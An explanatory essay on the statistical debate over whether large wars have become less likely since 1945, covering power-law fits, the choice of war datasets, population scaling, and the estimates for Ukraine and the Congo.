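# The statistical dispute over declining war deaths and what it teaches about estimating tail risks

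## The claim that war has declined, and the terms of the dispute

Political scientists, historians and statisticians disagree about whether the risk of very large wars has fallen since 1945. No war since then has come near the death toll of either World War, and the great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War of 1950–1953 at the latest. This period is called the long peace. Some scholars take it as evidence that the risk has fallen, and they credit nuclear weapons, trade, democracy or a shift in attitudes. Others reply that enormous wars were always rare and came at irregular intervals, so eight decades without one is about what chance would produce even if the risk had not changed.

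The main critics agree with the optimists that battle deaths (deaths in fighting, usually of soldiers only) have fallen since the Second World War, but they disagree about what the fall is evidence of. The same problem of interpretation arises for any rare catastrophe with a short record, including the disasters that some researchers fear from artificial intelligence.

### How the claim arose

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the long peace in a 1986 article. In a passage quoted by International Policy Digest, he wrote that the Cold War had produced "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" of the century. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel stress in *After the Hemoclysm* that Gaddis meant a relative peace, accompanied by record stockpiles of arms and a string of devastating limited wars. He was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had got through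 forty years of provocations without an unlimited war.

Political scientists soon tried to estimate how unlikely this peace was. In 1991 Jack Levy cited a calculation, based on the previous five centuries, that the chance of forty-four years without a war among the great powers was about one in two hundred. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, thought this badly overstated how unusual such a peace was. They added up the years that each pair of major powers had spent at peace between 1816 and 2000, which came to 2,660, and found 881 overlapping forty-two-year stretches of peace among them. They therefore put the probability of such a stretch at about one third. But a pair of states can stay at peace for decades while both fight somebody else, as Britain and France did between 1816 and 1940. Levy's figure is for peace among all the great powers at once, which is much less likely,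 so the one-third estimate does not refute it.

Siverson and Ward's argument about definitions was stronger. The Correlates of War project (COW), whose list of 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 underlies most of the dispute, classes China as a major power from 1950. By that classification, the Korean War was a great-power war, so the long peace starts in 1953.

The political scientist John Mueller gave a reason to expect the peace to last. In *The Remnants of War*, Mueller (2013) argues that war is an idea, like dueling or slavery, and that societies can abandon it. He had been saying so since the Cold War. Pearson's textbook chapter *War and Violence in World Politics* quotes him arguing in 1989 that developed countries still have conflicts of interest but have increasingly abandoned the notion that war is the way to resolve them. By 2009 he thought that both international and civil war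 might be close to disappearing. Good Authority's *no more war* introduced this view as sounding "flat-out wrong" before asking readers to follow the argument.

In 2006, Bethany Lacina, Nils Petter Gleditsch and Bruce Russett divided the world's battle deaths by its population to get the risk that a randomly chosen person would die in battle in a given year. They found that this risk had declined since the Second World War. According to figures The New York Times later printed, annual battle deaths per 100,000 people fell from almost 300 during the Second World War to almost 30 during the Korean War, the low teens during the Vietnam War, single digits in the late 1970s and 1980s, and fewer than 1 in the early twenty-first century.

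### What Pinker claimed

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, brought all this to a wide audience in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). The book covers violence of nearly every kind, from tribal raiding to spanking, and the long peace takes up one of its six chapters on historical declines. In that chapter, Pinker claims only that wars between great powers and between developed countries have fallen to roughly zero since 1945, a level without precedent. In another, he argues more tentatively that civil war and terrorism have receded since the Cold War ended.

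Nassim Taleb, the former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, attacked the book in an essay called "The Long Peace is a Statistical Illusion". Pinker replied with some heat in *Fooled by Belligerence* that Taleb had misread him on nearly every point. Much of the reply lists claims he said he had not made. He had not claimed that the average of the distribution of war deaths had changed, and had in fact written that power-law distributions, which scholars usually fit to war deaths, have no calculable average. (This is true only of those with the heaviest tails, though war sizes appear to belong to that group.) He also had not said that great wars were impossible, or that the world was safer in every respect. He argued that the chance of war may have fallen while the damage the worst imaginable war would do has risen, and that if so, whether the world is "safer" overall is a matter of semantics.

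The book supports Pinker on the main point, because it does take heavy tails into account. In a passage that Spagat and colleagues reproduce, he explains that under a power law extreme values are "extremely unlikely but not astronomically unlikely", and he applies this to war. He argues that a war that kills 100 million people is extremely improbable and one that kills a billion is even less probable, but that both are possible in an age of nuclear weapons.

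Pinker does claim that luck is a poor explanation of the long peace. If luck alone explained it, France and Germany would be as likely to go to war now as in earlier centuries, which he finds hard to believe. The drop was sudden and close to total. States have nearly stopped conquering each other's territory. Conscription, the length of military service and military spending as a share of GDP have all fallen, and the governments of developed countries no longer plan wars against one another. He adds that scholars made many of these observations more than three decades earlier, so nobody picked them after the fact to make a lucky run look meaningful.

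The suddenness of the drop is the weakest part of this evidence, because the dispute is about what the run of zeros means. The decline of conquest and conscription is stronger evidence, since it comes from outside the count of wars. But it bears much more on whether France and Germany will fight again than on whether a nuclear war will someday kill 100 million people. Pinker agrees with Taleb that nobody can put a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic war or an upper bound on its damage. He speculates that all-out nuclear war was likelier at the height of the Cold War than it has been since.

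### The critics and the lucky run

Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb argued in statistical papers that the distribution of war deaths has such a heavy tail that a few quiet decades are very little evidence of a decline. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset found in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that the record since 1823 fits a model that assumes no change. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller could not distinguish the distribution of war sizes after the Second World War from the one before it. He had already argued, according to the Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?* (2013), that states fight less often mainly because they are less able to, and that their willingness to fight shows no clear trend.

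All of them share the idea that a long period without an enormous war can occur by chance, even if the underlying risk has not changed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a war starts every two years and that each has a 1 percent chance of being enormous. Eighty years would bring forty wars, and the chance that none of them is enormous would be 0.99^40, or about 67 percent. People who lived through such a period might well credit the absence of enormous wars to some change in the world.

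That shows only that the quiet since 1945 could have occurred even if the danger had not changed. Other researchers think they can detect a change. Spagat and colleagues, who use a broader list of wars than Clauset does, find that the rate at which conventional wars begin fell sharply after 1950.

### Richardson's model and the statistical terms

The model Clauset tested goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a pacifist and pioneer of numerical weather forecasting. Richardson studied what he called deadly quarrels, from murders to world wars. In the interstate wars of 1820 to 1945, he found one pattern in the sizes of wars and another in when they start. Together, these patterns are enough to simulate a history of war.

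The sizes of wars follow a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are rare but common enough to dominate the total. According to Pinker's summary of Richardson, 2 percent of wars account for 80 percent of the deaths. Human height, by contrast, is not heavy-tailed. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 meters, about 1.6 times the average, and no single person can noticeably affect the combined height of a city's residents.

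Richardson went further and proposed a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding a size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), where *a* is the tail exponent. If *a* is 0.5, wars at least a hundred times as large are ten times as rare, because the square root of 100 is 10. The same factor applies at every scale, whether from ten thousand deaths to a million or from a million to a hundred million. Clauset estimates the exponent for the larger interstate wars at about 0.53 (he reports 1.53 because he uses the density exponent, which is one higher). Under a bell curve, by contrast, each further step up in size reduces the probability by a much larger factor than the step before, and very large events soon become practically impossible.

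Clauset illustrates this with human height. If the heights of Americans followed a power law but kept their real average of about 1.7 meters, some 180 million people would stand only 17 centimeters tall. Nearly 60,000 would match the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, at 381 meters. Someone walking past them all in random order would meet only tiny people for long stretches, and an average taken during such a stretch would be much too low. Meeting the 381-meter person among the first thousand would raise the running average by about 38 centimeters. The critics suspect that the period since 1945 is a similar stretch, in which the very largest wars happen not to have occurred.

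Richardson proposed that wars begin according to a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. The chance of seeing no event for *t* years at a rate of *r* per year is *e*^(−*rt*). In the COW data, a new interstate war begins every 1.91 years on average, so the chance of a three-year stretch with no new war is about 21 percent. That chance is the same even if the previous three years were quiet, because under a Poisson process a long peace makes a new war neither more nor less likely.

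Both parts of the model are stationary, meaning the rules that produce events do not change over time. A die thrown once a year for two centuries is a stationary process, even if the results come in streaks. Similarly, a stationary process of war can include both the slaughter of 1914–1945 and the decades of calm that followed. If somebody swapped the die for a loaded one in 1945, the process would no longer be stationary, but it might take many throws to detect the change.

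To test whether somebody swapped the die, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, usually that nothing changed. They then calculate a p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one they observed. By convention, they reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a large p-value does not prove that nothing changed.

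Levy's 0.005 is effectively a p-value. The null hypothesis is that great-power wars continued at their old rate, and a 0.005 chance of forty-four years without one implies a rate of about one war every eight years. Siverson and Ward list nine wars between major powers from 1816 to 1945, or one every fourteen years. At that rate, the chance of forty-four years without such a war is just under 5 percent, which makes the gap a borderline anomaly rather than a striking one.

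The peace has continued long after Levy wrote, which strengthens Pinker's narrow claim. At a rate of one war every fourteen years, the chance of none in the eighty-one years from 1946 through 2026 is about 0.4 percent. If Korea counts as a great-power war, the chance of one or none is 2.4 percent. That is still below the usual 5 percent threshold, but the result is fragile. Two of the nine earlier wars were border conflicts between Japan and the Soviet Union in 1938 and 1939, each of which counts as much here as a World War. Leaving them out raises the p-value to about 7 percent. The 1946 starting date is also suspect, because everyone chooses it knowing that a peace followed. And there were fewer great powers to fight each other. Siverson and Ward count an average of 11.8 pairs a year from 1947 to 2000, against 19.9 from 1871 to 1913. The evidence for a lower rate of great-power war is real,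 but weaker than the length of the peace suggests.

### Fewer wars, smaller wars, or a lower chance of an enormous one

People who argue about whether war has declined may be asking whether wars have become less frequent, whether a typical war has become less deadly, or whether an enormous war has become less likely, and the answers to these questions can differ.

In the invented world described earlier, a war starts every two years and one in a hundred is enormous. Over a century of fifty wars, the chance of at least one enormous war is about 40 percent. Halving the number of wars lowers that chance to 22 percent, provided the share that are enormous stays the same. But that share may rise if nuclear deterrence prevents mostly smaller wars. If half as many wars begin and one in fifty is enormous, the chance of an enormous war over a century is still about 40 percent.

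The typical size of wars is no better a guide to the risk of an enormous one. If field medicine and restraint halved the deaths in every war that now kills fewer than a million people, the median war would be half as deadly, but the chance of a war that kills 50 million would not change. Total deaths would fall noticeably in any period without an enormous war, which is most periods.

In much of the dispute, writers offer an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett measured deaths per head, which depend on both the frequency and the size of wars and are dominated by the largest ones. Pinker's firmest claim is about the frequency of war within one class of states. Taleb is concerned with the worst case, for which Pinker mostly declines to give odds. As Pinker himself says, a reader could accept both his account of France and Germany and Taleb's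 warning about nuclear war without contradiction.

### Armed conflict in 2025 and 2026

Armed conflict has become more frequent in recent years. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), the most widely used source on current wars, has records going back to 1946. Its June release, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), lists 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, more than in any earlier year. Eight of them were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen were wars, which the program defines as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. There had not been that many wars since 1992. Organized violence of all kinds killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to the program. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo overview that uses the program's data, puts the toll above 255,000.

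Deaths per head look less alarming. About 153,000 of the deaths in the Uppsala figures were battle-related, or roughly 1.9 per 100,000 people in a world of some 8.2 billion. That is about double the rate in the early 2000s and perhaps a fifteenth of the rate during the Korean War. The comparison is rough because sources differ on which deaths they include.

It is also probably too low, because it undercounts deaths in Ukraine. UCDP recorded at least 94,700 deaths in the Russia–Ukraine war in 2025, about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths worldwide. In November 2026 hackers gave journalists a database of death registrations from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) puts the registered Russian military dead at 490,000 or more by the end of September 2026, and the true number at around 700,000 after allowing for deaths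 not yet registered. *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026), from Meduza, which produced the estimate with Mediazona, explains that late registrations have grown so much since 2024 that a count without them is no longer usable. Averaged over the whole war, 700,000 deaths would be about 150,000 a year on the Russian side alone.

The best recent source covering both armies is *Russian Blood and Treasure*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It estimates 400,000 to 450,000 Russian and 125,000 to 150,000 Ukrainian military deaths up to June 2026. The Russian range is close to the number of registered deaths but well below the estimate that includes the missing. Adding the newer Russian figure to the CSIS range for Ukraine gives more than 800,000 dead soldiers. No major power has suffered losses like Russia's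 in any war since 1945.

This is still only about a twentieth of the 16.6 million battle deaths that COW records for the Second World War. Since Ukraine is not a great power, the long peace in Gaddis's sense survives. Mueller's suggestion that war was close to disappearing looks much less plausible than it did in 2009. It is harder to tell from this whether an enormous war has become less likely, because a war the size of Ukraine's would happen occasionally both under Richardson's model, in which the risk of war is constant, and under a model in which the risk has fallen somewhat. The COW list that most of the statistical tests rely on stops in 2003, so those tests omit the war in Ukraine and the recent jump in conflicts between states.

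## What counts as a war death, and how the choice changes the trend

The COW list leaves out far more than the wars since 2003. Its compilers had to decide which conflicts count as wars, whose deaths to include and when the series should begin. Researchers who made different choices produced a list in which the nineteenth century looks much more violent and the decades since 1950 look peaceful by comparison.

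### Three lists of wars

Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* explains and updates COW's original rules, which the political scientist J. David Singer and the historian Melvin Small drew up. The rules define a war as sustained combat between organized armed forces that kills at least 1,000 of their members within twelve months. The count excludes civilians but includes soldiers who later die of wounds or of diseases they caught in the war theater. When historians give only a combined total for dead and wounded, COW assumes three wounded for each death. Sarkees repeats the founders' warning that the results are "only estimates".

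An interstate war must have a recognized state on each side. The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* keeps colonial wars, civil wars and wars between non-state groups on separate lists, which Clauset's tests do not use.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, include a much wider range of events and deaths. Their list has 565 events with more than 3,000 deaths each, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. They count civilians as well as soldiers, and they include some killings by the regimes of Stalin and Mao. Some of their tolls include famine deaths and others cover only direct military victims, because historians reported them that way. The data are not public, which is one reason Spagat and colleagues set the analysis aside.

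Spagat and colleagues use Project Mars, a dataset that the political scientist Jason Lyall compiled. It covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, each with at least 500 battlefield deaths, and the belligerents need not be states. Lyall gives a low and a high estimate for each war and explains why he left out 90 borderline cases. "Conventional" means direct battle between military organizations, so the dataset excludes purely guerrilla wars, and a decline in its figures would show only a decline in conventional war.

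### The missing wars of the nineteenth century

Before 1920, a country counts as a state in COW only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with Britain and France, according to the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025). (Spagat and colleagues describe recognition by either power as enough, but the project's rule requires both.) This excludes much of the world. For 1816 to 1913, Spagat and colleagues count 16 purely European wars on the interstate list, 12 between Europeans and others, and 10 without Europeans. The list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa for that period, and none involving China until 1884, long after the Opium Wars. The interstate list also omits the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars.

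COW includes those civil wars on its civil war list, but a study that uses only the interstate list to represent all war leaves them out. Merging the lists doesn't easily fix this, because they count deaths differently. For colonial wars, Small and Singer originally counted only the state's own dead, since deaths on the other side "often went uncounted or unrecorded". COW has since gathered figures for both sides, but Spagat and colleagues find that its colonial and civil war tolls often seem closer to counts of all deaths the war caused than to counts of battle deaths.

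Others have tried to correct the list of states. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch's *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002* (2004) added wars and participants that COW's recognition rule had excluded. *State Membership in the International System*, by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, counts a country as a state if it had signed a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France.

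The starting date also affects the trend. Singer and Small chose 1816 because they thought the international system after Napoleon was distinctive. The first war that meets their interstate criteria began in 1823, so their series opens with a calm period. Mars starts in 1800 and so opens with the bloodshed of the Napoleonic Wars, though it misses the French Revolutionary Wars and the Seven Years' War.

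These choices reverse the trend in the number of wars, as the figures from Spagat and colleagues show:

| Nineteenth century relative to the period after 1950 | COW interstate list | Project Mars |
|---|---|---|
| New wars per year | about half | nearly double |
| Battle deaths per year | just under a third | a little over two-thirds |
| Battle deaths per year per 100,000 people | slightly lower | more than double |

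In the Mars dataset, about 1.5 wars began each year in the nineteenth century, 1.04 in 1900–1950 and 0.8 after that. Spagat (2023), in *The Decline of Conventional War*, calls COW "manifestly unfit" for judging whether war has declined. That criticism is fair if the question is how warlike the nineteenth century was, but less fair if it is whether recognized states have become less likely to fight each other, which is closer to what Clauset tested.

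Of the twenty largest wars that Mars includes and COW lacks, half began in the nineteenth century and only three after 1950. Many of the added wars were between a European empire and people it did not recognize as a state. Such wars became rarer partly because the empires ran out of land to conquer and then dissolved. This part of the decline in Mars is real, but it is weak evidence about whether nuclear powers will fight each other.

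Mars also doesn't show that big wars became rarer. The median war was deadlier in absolute numbers after 1950 than before. By the low estimates, more than 100,000 soldiers died in each of three wars before 1900, seven from 1900 through 1950, and four after 1950. That is ten such wars in the 151 years through 1950 and four in the next 61, or about one every 15 years in both periods. The Korean War falls in the earlier period because it began in 1950. Moving it to the later one would give one such war about every 17 years before 1950 and one every 12 years since. Fourteen wars are too few to settle the question, but the fall in the number of wars in Mars comes from the smaller ones.

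### Old wars and uncertain tolls

Cirillo and Taleb go back two thousand years, which gives them more wars but much worse information about them. Of their 565 events, 504 took place after 1500, or about one a year. Only 61 took place in the previous fifteen centuries, or one every 25 years. Smaller populations would produce fewer wars that reached 3,000 deaths, but Cirillo and Taleb attribute the apparent increase mostly to lost records. They have no data, for example, on wars in the Americas before Europeans arrived. But they doubt that historians have missed a war that killed a million or two, at least in Europe, Asia and Africa.

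Missing wars make the distant past look too peaceful, but historians' habit of grouping campaigns into single events makes it look too violent. Names such as "the Mongol invasions" or "the Hundred Years' War" cover campaigns that went on for generations, and such groupings are more common for antiquity and the Middle Ages. The Three Kingdoms period in China appears on the list as one event from 220 to 280 with 38 million deaths. With a 25-year limit on the length of an event, it would become three events averaging about 13 million deaths each. Cirillo and Taleb consider such a rule, then ask why the limit should be 25 years and not 17.

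Cirillo and Taleb treat every toll as a range. They draw random values between the lowest and highest estimates, remove some events at random, and refit the distribution each time. The estimated tail exponent barely changes, which suggests that errors in the tolls have little effect on the estimated shape of the tail. A trend over time is more sensitive to such errors. If older tolls are more exaggerated, the past will look worse than it was, even if the shape of the tail is right. Cirillo and Taleb restrict their test for a trend in the number of wars to the years after 1500, which avoids the worst of this problem.

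### Dividing by world population

Dividing deaths by population can change which war ranks as deadlier. Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate is 13 million deaths for China's An Lushan rebellion (755 to 763) and 73 million for the Second World War. The world war figure is far above COW's 16.6 million because it includes civilians. In absolute terms, the world war was more than five times as deadly. But the world had about 240 million people at the time of the rebellion and 2.3 billion at the time of the war, so the rebellion killed 5.4 percent of humanity and the war 3.2 percent. Scaled to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion, the tolls are 389 million and 228 million.

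The An Lushan rebellion was deadlier per head than the Second World War if it killed more than about 7.6 million people. The estimates on Cirillo and Taleb's list run from 8 million to 36 million, so it seems to have been deadlier. However, historians long inferred the toll from tax censuses, and a drop in registered taxpayers may only mean that fewer officials were left to register them. Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be ten times smaller. At 1.3 million deaths, the rebellion would have killed about 0.5 percent of humanity, equivalent to 39 million people in 2015, compared with 63 million for the First World War on the same scale. Rescaling to the 2015 population multiplies the eighth-century estimate by thirty, along with any error in it.

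The argument for dividing war deaths by population is that people care about how likely a person is to die in war. Spagat and colleagues compare this to crime statistics. In 2018, El Salvador's homicide rate was more than sixteen times India's, yet India had over twelve times as many homicides. Someone choosing where to live would want to know the rate. Cirillo and Taleb rescale mainly so that others can compare results. They side with the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asked why anyone should be content with a merely relative decrease.

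Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes each person contributes equally to violence, wherever they live, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He sees little evidence that the sizes of real conflicts grow in proportion to population. Dividing by population also nearly always produces a decline. World population grew about sevenfold between 1800 and 2011, so if wars had killed the same number of people every year, deaths per head would still have fallen by 86 percent.

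But leaving population out also assumes something, namely that a world of seven billion people should have no more war deaths than a world of one billion. Clauset himself grants that population surely plays some role. Richardson took a middle position, with a model in which the number of wars rises with world population to the power of 0.57. Tripling the population would then bring roughly 87 percent more wars, rather than 200 percent more. He instead found a slight decrease in the number of wars between 1820 and 1949, which he took as suggesting, but not proving, that people had become less warlike.

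Whether the Mars data show a decline in violence depends on how strongly war deaths grow with population. Annual battle deaths were almost 1.5 times as high after 1950 as in the nineteenth century, while the average population was roughly 3.7 times as high. The world after 1950 was therefore less violent than the nineteenth century would lead us to expect if deaths grow with population raised to a power above about 0.3, and more violent if the power is lower. Nobody has a good estimate of that power. A person's risk of dying in battle fell either way, but this is weak evidence that the causes of war have changed.

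### Medicine and the wounded

Deaths can also fall because more of the wounded survive. Fazal (2014), in *The Reports of War's Demise Have Been Somewhat Exaggerated*, points to healthier recruits, antibiotics, tourniquets, helicopter evacuation, and body armor. Armies historically had about three wounded for every soldier killed. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Nonfatal Casualties and the Changing Costs of War*, puts the recent American ratio between 10 and 17 to one. It also estimates that a 50 percent decline in armed conflict since 1946, measured by deaths, shrinks to less than 20 percent when the wounded are included.

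Better medicine can remove wars from the record by reducing the number of deaths. A war in 1820 with 4,000 dead and wounded would have killed about 1,000 soldiers, or one for about every three wounded, which is enough for COW to include it. At ten wounded per death, a war with the same 4,000 casualties would kill only 364, too few even for Mars's usual threshold. COW's shortcut for missing data can keep such a war in the record, because COW still assumes 1,000 deaths if historians give only the total of 4,000.

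Spagat and colleagues accept that better medicine has reduced war deaths, at least in rich countries, but they think this explains part of the decline and does not refute it. They note that better medicine also explains much of the fall in deaths in childbirth, which nobody considers an illusion. They are right if the question is how many people war kills, but Fazal is right if the question is how much fighting there is. Fazal concedes that most wars today are civil wars in poorer countries, where medical care has improved less.

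The argument matters little for the largest wars, because medicine cannot explain why no war the size of the Second World War has happened since 1945. If every army had ten wounded per death instead of three, a war with as many soldiers killed or wounded as the Second World War would kill about 6 million of them, not 16.6 million. That is still about ten times the military deaths in Ukraine on the CSIS estimates, and about seven times if the higher figure for Russian deaths from Mediazona and Meduza is right.

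In Ukraine the medical gains have partly reversed. The CSIS estimates imply that 2.1 to 2.5 Russians are wounded or missing for each one killed, which is worse than the historical ratio. The figure for Ukraine is about 3.2. Breaking Defense (2025) cites purported Russian documents that put the ratio as low as 1.3 in some sectors. Small drones target individual soldiers with charges big enough to kill, and they also attack the vehicles that come for the wounded. According to an interview published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, wounded soldiers often wait six to twelve hours for evacuation, and some wait days.

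### Disease, famine and the Second Congo War

Battle deaths are often a small share of the deaths a war causes. Historians think the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed tens of millions of people, but Mars records only about 100,000 killed in action. In every American war before the Second World War, disease killed more US soldiers than the enemy did. Spagat and colleagues argue that counting only battle deaths therefore hides much of the improvement since then. They treat COW's battle deaths as equivalent to Mars's, although COW's rules include soldiers who die of disease. Neither measure includes civilians who die of hunger or disease because of a war.

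Including civilians who die of disease and malnutrition makes the count depend on a guess about how many would have died in peacetime. The most disputed case is the Second Congo War, which began in 1998 and drew in more than six countries. *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, by Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues, reports five surveys for the International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, and estimates 5.4 million excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007. In the first four surveys, violence accounted for less than 10 percent of all deaths. Most people died of malaria, diarrhea, pneumonia, malnutrition and other conditions that are usually easy to prevent or treat.

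Excess deaths are the observed death rate minus a baseline rate, multiplied by the population and the length of the period. The last survey found 2.2 deaths per 1,000 people per month, against a baseline of 1.4, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. For about 60 million people over 16 months, that difference comes to roughly 770,000 excess deaths, but a baseline of 2.0 would give about 190,000.

The Human Security Report, a Canadian research project, proposed a higher baseline for the start of the war because it was the death rate in western Congo in 2000. The Congo Research Group (2010) defended the surveys' original baseline of 1.5, arguing that inflation and displacement had already raised the west's death rate above its peacetime level by 2000. Kapend, Bijak and Hinde (2020), in *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998‐2004*, think 1.5 is too low because the country had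 been deteriorating since the mid-1980s. They also object that the first two surveys covered only eastern areas affected by the war. They compare population projections with and without the conflict and estimate 1 to 1.9 million excess deaths. The demographers Lambert and Lohlé-Tart had earlier estimated 200,000, the lowest figure. The highest is 27 times as large.

Cirillo and Taleb use the absence of any conflict with more than 5 million deaths in the previous sixty years as their example of a gap too short to prove anything. Whether that gap existed depends on which deaths are counted. By the International Rescue Committee's figures, the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo passed 5 million, but only if the count includes the 2.1 million people who died after the war formally ended in 2002. Without them the toll is 3.3 million. The famine of 1959–1961 under Mao would also pass 5 million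 easily if it were counted, and Cirillo and Taleb's list does include some of the violence of Mao's regime.

The number of such events since 1945 can therefore be zero, one or two, depending on the definition. A count that includes deaths from hunger and disease in Congo must also include those in the Taiping Rebellion, which would raise the nineteenth century's toll by far more. No consistent record of total deaths exists for both centuries, so most of the statistical work relies on battle deaths.

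## Fitting the distribution of war sizes

To estimate the probability of a war larger than any on record, researchers fit a formula to the sizes of known wars and extend it to larger sizes. Clauset did this with the battle deaths in COW's interstate wars, and Cirillo and Taleb did it with their longer list of conflicts. They used different formulas and report their results on different scales, but both found very heavy tails.

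### A power law for battle deaths

Power laws rarely describe the small values in a dataset, so Clauset had to decide how large a war must be before the law applies. He used a method he had set out with Shalizi and Newman in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). The method tries each observed size as the threshold, discards everything smaller, and fits the best power law to the rest. It then compares the share of real cases that reach each size with the share that the fitted law predicts. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and the method keeps the threshold with the smallest distance.

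In simulations, Clauset and colleagues found that setting the threshold too low can badly distort the exponent, because the fit then includes cases that do not follow a power law. Setting it somewhat too high throws away good data but does little harm.

The best threshold for the COW wars is 7,061 battle deaths, which leaves 51 of the 95 wars. The distribution curves more below this threshold than a power law would, and Clauset suggests that different processes may produce the smaller wars.

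He estimated the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed wars most probable. For a power law this comes down to a short formula:

*a* = *n* / [ln(*x*₁/*x*_min) + ln(*x*₂/*x*_min) + … + ln(*x*ₙ/*x*_min)]

Here *n* is the number of wars above the threshold, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are their sizes, and *x*_min is the threshold. The tail exponent *a* is one divided by the average logarithm of a war's size relative to the threshold. A war right at the threshold contributes 0 to the sum, a war ten times as large contributes 2.3, and the Second World War contributes 7.8. The average over the 51 wars is about 1.9, so *a* is about 0.53, or 1.53 as a density exponent (α).

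Because the formula uses logarithms, the Second World War supplies only 8 percent of the sum, even though it killed 2,356 times as many soldiers as the threshold. Without that war, and with the same threshold, the exponent would rise from 0.53 to about 0.56. This change is well within the standard error, which is roughly *a*/√*n*, or 0.53/√51 = 0.07.

Maximum likelihood finds a best-fitting power law even for data that do not follow one, so Clauset also tested the fit by simulation. He generated many artificial records of 95 wars each. Each war had a 51 in 95 chance of being drawn from the fitted power law, and otherwise was copied from one of the 44 smaller real wars. He then fitted a new power law to each record. In 78 percent of the records, the wars were farther from their fitted law than the real wars were from theirs, so the p-value is 0.78. Clauset and colleagues reject a power law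 only if the p-value is 0.1 or less.

The fitted law also passes a simpler check, predicting about 25 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths when there were 24. Spagat and colleagues reran the calculation in an appendix to *After the Hemoclysm* and got nearly the same answer, with a density exponent of 1.51 above 6,525 deaths and a p-value of 0.63. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) still uses the fit.

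But a p-value of 0.78 is much weaker evidence for a power law than it looks. Clauset and colleagues ran the test on artificial data from three distributions, only one of which was a power law. With 100 observations or fewer, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three, so the test usually failed to reject a power law for the other two. The war record has only 51 observations above the threshold. By their rule of thumb of 50, that is just enough to estimate an exponent, but it is too few to show that a power law is the right formula.

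### The generalized Pareto distribution

Cirillo and Taleb chose their formula, the generalized Pareto distribution, on theoretical grounds. James Pickands, August Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved in the 1970s that, for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a threshold fit this family of curves more closely as the threshold rises. Researchers can therefore use it to study the largest events without knowing the distribution of the rest.

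If *w* is the number of deaths beyond the threshold, the chance of exceeding *w* is

(1 + ξ*w*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale parameter σ sets where the curve bends, and the shape parameter ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When *w* is large, the 1 hardly matters and the formula becomes a power law with tail exponent 1/ξ, so the generalized Pareto distribution is a power law that can bend near the threshold.

Cirillo and Taleb chose the threshold largely by eye. One of their tools was a plot showing, for each possible threshold, the average amount by which larger events exceed it. The plot rises in a straight line for a power law and stays flat for an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail. They settled on a threshold of 25,000 deaths, which 331 of their 565 events exceed. For tolls rescaled to the 2015 world population, they used 145,000, though they found that 50,000 would also give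 a satisfactory fit.

Clauset and colleagues criticize such visual methods as subjective. The theorem also applies to high thresholds without specifying how high, and a threshold that 59 percent of the events exceed may not be high enough. However, a goodness-of-fit test of the rescaled data, after a small adjustment for the limit that world population sets, did not reject the distribution (p = 0.37).

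The estimates of ξ were 1.50 for the original tolls, with a standard error of 0.12, and 1.59 for the rescaled ones. To compare them with the COW result, one only has to divide 1 by ξ:

| Conflicts covered | Threshold (deaths) | Reported value | Tail exponent *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| COW interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 7,061 | α = 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Conflicts since AD 1, original tolls | 25,000 | ξ = 1.50 | 0.67 |
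| Conflicts since AD 1, rescaled tolls | 145,000 | ξ = 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Conflicts since 1500, original tolls | 25,000 | ξ = 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Wars from 768 to 2019 | 70,000 | ξ = 1.3 | 0.77 |

The last row comes from *Statistics of War Casualties* (Mokhov, 2019), a Delft thesis that Cirillo supervised, so it is not a fully independent check. Other researchers have found similar values. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives a density exponent of about 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars, depending on the period and the kinds of war included. This corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7.

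The gap between 0.53 and 0.67 matters because wars a hundred times as large are about 11 times as rare under the smaller exponent and 22 times as rare under the larger one. But the gap is only about one and a half times the combined standard error, and the lists count different deaths over different periods, so it is not strong evidence that either estimate is wrong.

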